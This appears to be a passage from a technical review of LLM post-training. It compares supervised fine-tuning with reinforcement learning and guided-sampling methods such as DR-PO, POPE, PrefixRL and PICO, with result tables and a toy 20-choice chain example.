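Held-out loss was also a good predictor, which is more surprising because in theory loss and coverage can move in opposite directions. It probably worked here because these runs differed mainly in how long they repeated the same data, and overfitting worsens both loss and coverage. The table has gaps because held-out loss is not comparable between models trained on different kinds of demonstrations. It could also be misleading for TailSFT, which is designed to fit some demonstrations less closely. In the graph task, the filtered models had a higher loss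 but a better pass@8.

Kang and colleagues also found that repeating examples can help. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. The correlations leave out the Qwen3 models, whose scores after RL were nearly the same whatever SFT they had received. Choosing the SFT checkpoint carefully would have gained little for such models.

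### How much depends on the demonstrations

Training on short, easy examples narrows a model more than training on a random selection, so the data may cause some of the narrowing. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the data directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on solutions to math problems and tested it on math and on 12 general reasoning benchmarks. For comparison, training the same model with GRPO on the same problems raised its average on the general benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

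The first experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one correct solution per problem, written either by a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or by a GRPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. Both sources brought math scores to about the level of RL, but neither matched RL on general reasoning. Solutions from the GRPO-trained version led to better general reasoning than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of 70% GRPO-trained and 30% Qwen3-14B solutions did better still.

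Some of the gap may come from answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1, compared with 9.2 before any training. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1, so the trained model probably failed to give its answers in the form the benchmark expects.

The amount of data also mattered. GRPO had used eight responses per problem, whereas SFT had used only one. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, its general reasoning came close to the RL model's. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match RL's total, made it equal to the RL model's. At that size, a mixture with 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger model did better than RL. The researchers suggest that the incorrect solutions helped because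 many of their intermediate steps were right.

To see what the extra data contributed, they had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on those datasets also used the rare methods more often on the general benchmarks and solved more questions with them. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that more varied solutions improved pass@32 after SFT.

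Hou and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about narrowing, because they compare data sources and amounts by accuracy instead of pass@k and don't run RL after SFT. Their best data also came mostly from a model that had already been through RL, so a developer would have to run RL before building the demonstrations.

However, the composition of the demonstrations cannot be the only cause of narrowing. Chen, Raventós and colleagues lowered pass@256 by 20 points just by repeating the same demonstrations, and in the TailSFT experiments, the filter and the learning rate affected pass@16 even when the data was fixed. Varied demonstrations give the model more variety to preserve, but training on them too hard can still remove that variety.

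### Preference rewards

All four papers judge success by correct answers, working programs or valid proofs, and none tests its findings with preference rewards. Kang and colleagues leave DPO to future work. It is therefore unclear whether the SFT model with the highest pass@k is also the best one for preference optimization. InstructGPT's SFT stage was long, and held-out loss rose during it. Kang and colleagues' results would count against that approach if the final stage had been GRPO on math, but they may not apply to PPO with a learned reward.

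A version of pass@16 for preferences would also be harder to measure. One could draw 16 responses and record the highest reward-model score, but a wider range of responses is more likely to include a bad one that the reward model overrates. A higher score could mean that the SFT model covers more good responses, or only that it covers more bad responses that the reward model overrates. People would have to judge the highest-scoring responses to tell which.

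## Experiments that use demonstrations to guide sampling

Guided sampling gives a model the first part of a demonstration as context and lets it write the rest, instead of training it to reproduce demonstrations. Training then reinforces the continuations that succeed. The method aims to get the coverage that demonstrations offer without the narrowing that SFT can cause. Almost all the evidence comes from RL with checkable rewards; the exception is one method for RLHF.

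### A chain of 20 choices

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence earns a reward. A model that chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million.

Now suppose a demonstration shows the right sequence. The trainer can start the model after the first 19 correct choices, leaving only the last one. The model gets this right half the time, so the first success takes two attempts on average, and training then makes it choose correctly every time. Next, the trainer starts the model after 18 correct choices. The model has already learned the last choice, so it has only one new choice to learn, which again takes two attempts on average. Learning all 20 choices this way takes about 40 attempts.

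That figure is for a model that keeps everything it learns. If the model makes each learned choice correctly 95% of the time, the total rises to about 68 attempts, and the finished model completes the sequence only 36% of the time.

It also assumes a restart point at every step. With a single restart point halfway, the model needs about 1,000 attempts to learn the last ten choices and another 1,000 to find the first ten by chance. The total of about 2,000 is still 500 times smaller than a million. Most methods for language models resemble this single-restart case, because they use only one or a few starting points per problem.

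SFT on the demonstrated sequence would solve this task without any attempts. Guided sampling is useful when copying the demonstration has side effects. For example, a person's solution to a math problem may take half a page, while a reasoning model works through thousands of tokens and may get worse if it learns to write like the person.

### Restarts with a learned preference reward

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) adapted restarts to preference optimization in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*. They cite earlier RL research on restarts, including Salimans and Chen's work on learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from preferences alone in several games, including that one. Restarting a game partway through requires a simulator that can load a saved state, but a language model can restart from the partial text alone.

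DR-PO first trains a reward model on human comparisons. It then repeatedly picks a response from a dataset, cuts it at a random point and has the current policy finish it. The reward model scores the result, and PPO updates the policy. The objective keeps the usual KL penalty toward the SFT model.

Chang and colleagues tested DR-PO on the Reddit summarization data with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using human-written summaries for the restarts. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human ones:

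| Method | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6% | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 16.8 |

DR-PO's win rate was about eight points higher than PPO's, though it moved hardly any further from the reference. The SFT model had already trained on the same human summaries, so the restarts improved results without new demonstrations. In single runs with different shares of restarts, the win rate rose from 60.7% with none to 66.5% with half and 68.5% with all.

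This is not a test of the hardest coverage problem, because PPO, with its graded reward, was already improving a lot without restarts.

DR-PO's theoretical guarantee also applies only to target policies that the SFT model already covers. In the theory, restart points come from the SFT model's own responses, so restarts reduce exploration only if those responses are good. The number of continuations needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio of how often the target policy takes a given action in a given state to how often the SFT model does. For a model that chooses at random in the 20-step chain, that ratio is 2²⁰, because its attempts almost never stay on the rewarded path for long.

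### POPE: prefixes from human solutions

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied guided sampling to math problems that a model almost never solves. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts and took a solution to each from a human or another trusted source. A program assigned the reward by checking the final answer.

For each problem, they tried solution prefixes of several lengths and kept the shortest one that let the model succeed at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instructed the model to study the partial solution and continue from it. They trained the model using GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems.

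A prefix helps because it makes groups with both successes and failures more common. For example, if it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the share of groups that contain a success rises from 0.8% to 57% with eight samples per problem.

Qu and colleagues first tried to make progress without demonstrations. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable token choices, but the model solved no more problems than with ordinary GRPO, and its token choices became so random that training did not recover. Loosening the clipping limit to give rare successes more influence had similar results. In the chain, a model that chooses at random already has maximum entropy but succeeds only once in a million attempts, which shows why extra randomness may not help.

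Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary training. When every sample fails, pass@k is also zero, so training for it provides no more signal than ordinary training does.

Another idea is to mix in easier problems, in the hope that the model will learn skills from them that carry over. The next table shows the results with and without guidance. The easy problems are ones the starting model solved about 30% of the time, and HMMT 2025 is a math competition outside the training data.

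| Training problems | Guidance | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard only | No | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard only | Yes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | No | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | Yes | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
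| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | No | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | Yes | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

Without guidance, adding easy problems made the model worse at the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of RL to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of the others. In a test with two problems, adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one. Guidance largely prevented this, because it let the model earn reward on the hard problems early in training too.

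When training used only hard problems, guidance added two points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts. These gains were measured on the training problems, so some could come from remembering answers. The competition scores avoid that concern, but the benefit was uneven. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, guidance raised pass@1 by 3.4 points on HMMT but only 0.1 on the easier AIME 2025.

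On fresh samples, the starting model solved the selected problems 0.6% of the time on average. This low but nonzero coverage explains how ordinary GRPO could make progress. The human prefixes therefore made rare successes common on some problems, and on others they may have supplied a step the model would never have found.

Giving the model a prefix of a human-written solution works only if the model can complete the rest. Qu and colleagues expect that when a model lacks the necessary knowledge, developers may still have to train it directly on the solution.

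### PrefixRL: prefixes from the model's own successes

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur (also an author of *POPE*), Wang and colleagues (2026) propose PrefixRL, a closely related method, but they take most of the prefixes from the starting model. They sample solutions to each problem until one is correct, then cut that solution at several points to make prefixes. They run RL on the problems both with and without these prefixes, again rewarding correct final answers.

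PrefixRL masks the gradient on the prefix, so only the tokens that the current model generates affect the update. Without the mask, each success would also push up the probability of the prefix, much as SFT would. Standard off-policy RL learns from responses that another policy generated, and it reweights each token to correct for the mismatch between the two policies. Setlur and colleagues found that these weights could be as small as 0.001 and that training this way was noisy and sometimes collapsed.

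#### What the theorems guarantee

The consistency theorem shows that, at the optimum, training on prefixed problems does not divert the model from solving the original ones. It assumes that each problem has one correct recorded solution and that some policy μ, within the class that training can reach, reproduces every recorded solution with certainty. PrefixRL maximizes the total success rate over prefixed and original problems. Because μ succeeds on all of them, any policy that maximizes this total must also succeed on all of them, including every original problem.

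This result depends on keeping the original problems in the mixture. A policy trained only on prefixed problems could reach the maximum without solving a problem from the beginning. The theorem also doesn't establish which kind of problem improves first if training stops before reaching the optimum.

A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best success rate. For a version of PrefixRL with T updates and N continuations per update, the shortfall is at most of the order of

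√( KL(μ ‖ π₀) / T ) + √( log(T·|F|/δ) / N )

with probability at least 1 − δ. π₀ is the starting model, and |F| is the number of candidate functions for predicting success from a partial response. Unlike Chang and colleagues' bound, this one contains no coverage ratio, because the restart points come from solutions known to be correct.

The bound's usefulness depends on the KL term. Setlur and colleagues say that if no problem needed more than R attempts to find a solution, this term is of the order of log R, or about 7 for R = 1,000. But this estimate treats μ as the starting model restricted to its correct responses, whereas the theorem requires μ to reproduce one particular solution. The KL is then the negative log-probability of that exact text, which is 513 for a solution of 10,000 tokens, each with probability 0.95. After 1,000 updates, the first term of the bound is 0.08 with the smaller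 KL and 0.72 with the larger one, which makes the bound loose because success rates only range from 0 to 1.

The third result is a worst-case comparison. For responses of length H, there is a starting model and a reward for which PrefixRL's success rate exceeds that of standard RL by at least

1 − T·N·e^(−H)

as long as the total number of samples, T·N, is far below e^H. With H = 20 and a million samples, the gap is at least 0.998. The reasoning is the same as in the chain: PrefixRL learns the last steps first and works backwards, while standard RL waits for a success that almost never comes.

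This comparison leaves out the work of finding the recorded solutions. In the chain, a model that had to discover the right sequence would still need about a million attempts before anyone could cut a prefix from it. The large advantage therefore exists only when the solutions come from another source or earlier work has already found them.

#### What happened in training

The main experiments used 1,000 math problems. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, already fine-tuned on reasoning demonstrations, had failed all 512 of its attempts at each one. Rejection sampling then found one correct solution to every problem, so the model covered all of them, though with very low probability. Each problem appeared once in its original form and three times with the first 40% to 80% of the solution included.

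PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest baseline (SFT on the recorded solutions, then RL) with about half the compute, including the compute used to find those solutions. Its final accuracy on the unguided training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher than the baseline's. When Setlur and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, the difference was about 30 points.

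PrefixRL also did better on competitions outside the training set. Its advantage on AIME 2025 grew with the number of attempts, from 18 points at pass@8 to 28 at pass@64. On the training problems, pass@32 kept rising under PrefixRL but leveled off under the other methods.

These gains came from making existing coverage usable. Standard RL would also have occasionally solved such problems, but each success would have contributed to only one update. PrefixRL stores the success and reuses it throughout training. Prefixes written by Qwen worked about as well for the Llama model as Llama's own. But Llama could already solve those training problems occasionally, so this does not show that prefixes can replace missing coverage. POPE comes closer to testing whether they can, because it uses human solutions.

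### SFT on the same solutions

Both groups compared guided sampling with SFT on the demonstrations that supplied the prefixes. In Setlur and colleagues' experiment, SFT followed by RL improved pass@1, but pass@64 started to fall after about 100 RL steps. The model's entropy had dropped sharply during SFT and kept dropping during RL, so additional samples increasingly repeated the same attempts.

Qu and colleagues' SFT baselines did worse than RL without any demonstrations:

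| Training on the hard problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| RL, no demonstrations | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| SFT on a prefix plus the model's own correct continuation | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| RL with guidance (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% |

SFT on full human solutions also lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from the starting model's 48% to 34%, which suggests that it disrupted reasoning the model already had. Keeping the model's own continuation did less damage. The scores in the table may be from before RL, because Qu and colleagues introduce these baselines as SFT followed by RL but present RL from the second SFT model as a separate experiment. In that experiment, RL from the SFT model still solved fewer problems than POPE.

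These baselines are a narrow form of SFT, with one solution per problem and at most about a thousand problems. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that more solutions would reduce the loss of entropy, but at a higher cost. Bansal and colleagues, who had about 23 solutions per question, got their best pass@1 from SFT followed by RL. Guided sampling has beaten SFT on a small set of demonstrations, but neither group compared it with SFT on a large, varied set.

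Both groups kept SFT in the pipeline. The Llama model had gone through SFT on reasoning demonstrations, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions, which Qu and colleagues consider necessary for using a partial solution. Both groups' experiments show how to use additional demonstrations after an initial SFT stage.

### Prefix-RFT, BREAD and joint decoding

Other methods differ in how much of the demonstration they use and whether they train on it. Prefix-RFT joins a prefix from an expert demonstration to a continuation by the current model and treats the result as one response. Setlur and colleagues group it with methods that train the model to imitate at least part of the demonstration, which makes it a mixture of SFT and guided sampling. BREAD branches the model's attempts from points in an expert solution. Qu and colleagues say that such earlier work mostly studied problems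 that were not extremely hard and models that write short answers.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, give the model no prefix at all. In their method, PICO, a teacher model sees the expert solution and influences the student's choice of each token. PICO uses the teacher only when all eight of the student's own attempts at a problem fail. It then produces one more response as follows:

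1. The student ranks the possible next tokens without seeing the expert solution, and the teacher ranks them after seeing it.
2. PICO keeps the tokens that are among both the student's top 50 and the teacher's top k. It uses the smallest k, up to 20, for which the remaining tokens hold at least 80% of the student's probability. If no such k exists, the student chooses freely.
3. The student samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to its own probabilities.
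4. If the finished response is correct, it replaces one of the eight failures in the GRPO update.

Suppose the student gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 35% and 10%, and the teacher ranks B first and A second. B has only 35%, so PICO also keeps A, which brings the total to 85%. The student then samples A 59% of the time and B 41%.

A token with more than 20% probability under the student can never drop out, because the other tokens together have less than 80%. In the chain of even choices, PICO would keep both options at every step, so it would not help. It should work best when attempts fail because of many small errors, each unlikely by itself, and worst when the student gives the wrong choice a high probability at a crucial point.

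Removing unlikely tokens can still have a very large effect over a whole response. In training, the remaining tokens held up to about 94% of the student's probability on average. If they hold exactly 94% at each step of a 200-token response, any response that PICO permits becomes about 240,000 times more likely than under the student alone. PICO found correct responses to about 80% of the math problems that the 4-billion-parameter student had failed on every attempt.

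Wang and colleagues compared PICO with GRPO, Prefix-RFT and LUFFY, which adds complete expert solutions to the model's own samples. All four used checkable rewards. Accuracy is averaged over six benchmarks, and pass@16 over three math competitions with 93 problems in total.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
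| GRPO | 27.9% | 34.5% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Prefix-RFT | 25.5% | 33.6% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| LUFFY | 29.8% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 39.1% |
| PICO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.4% | 45.5% |

PICO had the best average accuracy at both sizes. But the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had post-training that the base models lacked, so some of the gain may come from the teacher's ability rather than the expert solutions. The extra decoding also increased the time per training step from 28 to 44 minutes, and the comparison does not adjust for this. A version that used the teacher's responses directly scored 33.8% on the four math benchmarks, against 37.2% for PICO and 32.7% for GRPO, which supports the idea that responses closer to the student's own are easier to learn from.

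### Does the model learn to reach the expert's states?

Wang and colleagues avoid prefixes because a model trained with guided sampling may learn to continue from a point that an expert reached without learning to get there itself. In the chain with one restart point halfway, mastering the last ten choices doesn't help the model with the first ten. At test time there is no prefix, so the model would rarely reach the point where it could use what it learned.

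Setlur and colleagues tested this by training only on prefixed problems and measuring accuracy on the original ones. Accuracy first improved for prefixes of about the length used in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. When they trained only on very long prefixes, transfer was much slower, but accuracy without a prefix had still risen measurably after 800 steps. DR-PO provides similar evidence for preference rewards. Its best win rate came from runs in which every training sample started from a human summary, even though the model started from the post alone at test time.

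This transfer does not happen in the chain because each choice there is separate. A language model uses the same weights for every position, so learning to solve the second half of a problem can change how it approaches the first. Setlur and colleagues tracked the model's strategies on two hard problems by counting words that identify them. On one problem, the model initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in almost 90% of its guided responses, because many of the prefixes mentioned it. During training, it gradually dropped the theorem and adopted another approach that had appeared in fewer than 2% of responses. Its unguided responses changed in the same way, although it never trained on them, so it was not just learning to reproduce the prefix.

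Qu and colleagues offer a different explanation. Reasoning models often go back and redo earlier steps, so a guided response can contain steps the model could also have reached from the beginning. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the partial solution. The model then did better on guided problems but worse on unguided ones, as their explanation predicts. Setlur and colleagues doubt that joining familiar stretches of reasoning explains all of the transfer, because strategies also changed at the start of unguided responses. Both processes may contribute.

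The experiment with the instruction also partly supports the objection, because a small change in how the model used the prefix made it more dependent on guidance. The content of the context also matters. In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained the model on one problem with a different problem and its solution in the context. When the two problems shared a strategy, pass@4 rose to 63% on the training problem and 60% on the one in the context, compared with 18% when they trained on the first problem alone. Unrelated problems produced no such gain.

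Prefix-RFT's low scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison only weakly support the objection, because Prefix-RFT also imitates part of the demonstration. The comparison did not include POPE or PrefixRL, which use demonstrations without imitating them. In all of these experiments, what the model had learned still had to put the unguided problem within its reach. Keeping unguided problems in the training mixture, as POPE and PrefixRL normally do, lets RL reinforce the first unguided attempts that succeed.

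### Guidance does not change the reference

Guided sampling changes which responses the model samples, but a KL penalty still measures distance from the same reference policy. SFT before preference optimization usually changes both the samples and the reference.

In the chain, a reference that chooses at random gives the rewarded path a probability of about one in a million. As in the earlier example of one rare response, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 then completes the path only about 2% of the time, however many successes guided sampling finds. From the halfway point, the same policy succeeds about 96% of the time. A KL penalty can therefore produce the failure that the objection describes, in which the model continues well from the expert's position but rarely gets there.

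Most of these methods avoid the problem by omitting the penalty. POPE uses none by default, and Wang and colleagues set β to zero for every RL method they compared, including Prefix-RFT. PrefixRL's objective contains only the reward. The version in its theorems limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, much as a reference reset does.

DR-PO keeps the penalty for moving away from the SFT model to guard against reward-model errors. Its restarts can help the policy find better summaries within the range the penalty allows, but they can't widen that range. If good responses are very rare under the reference, preference optimization with guided sampling would also need a weaker penalty, a reset reference or more SFT.
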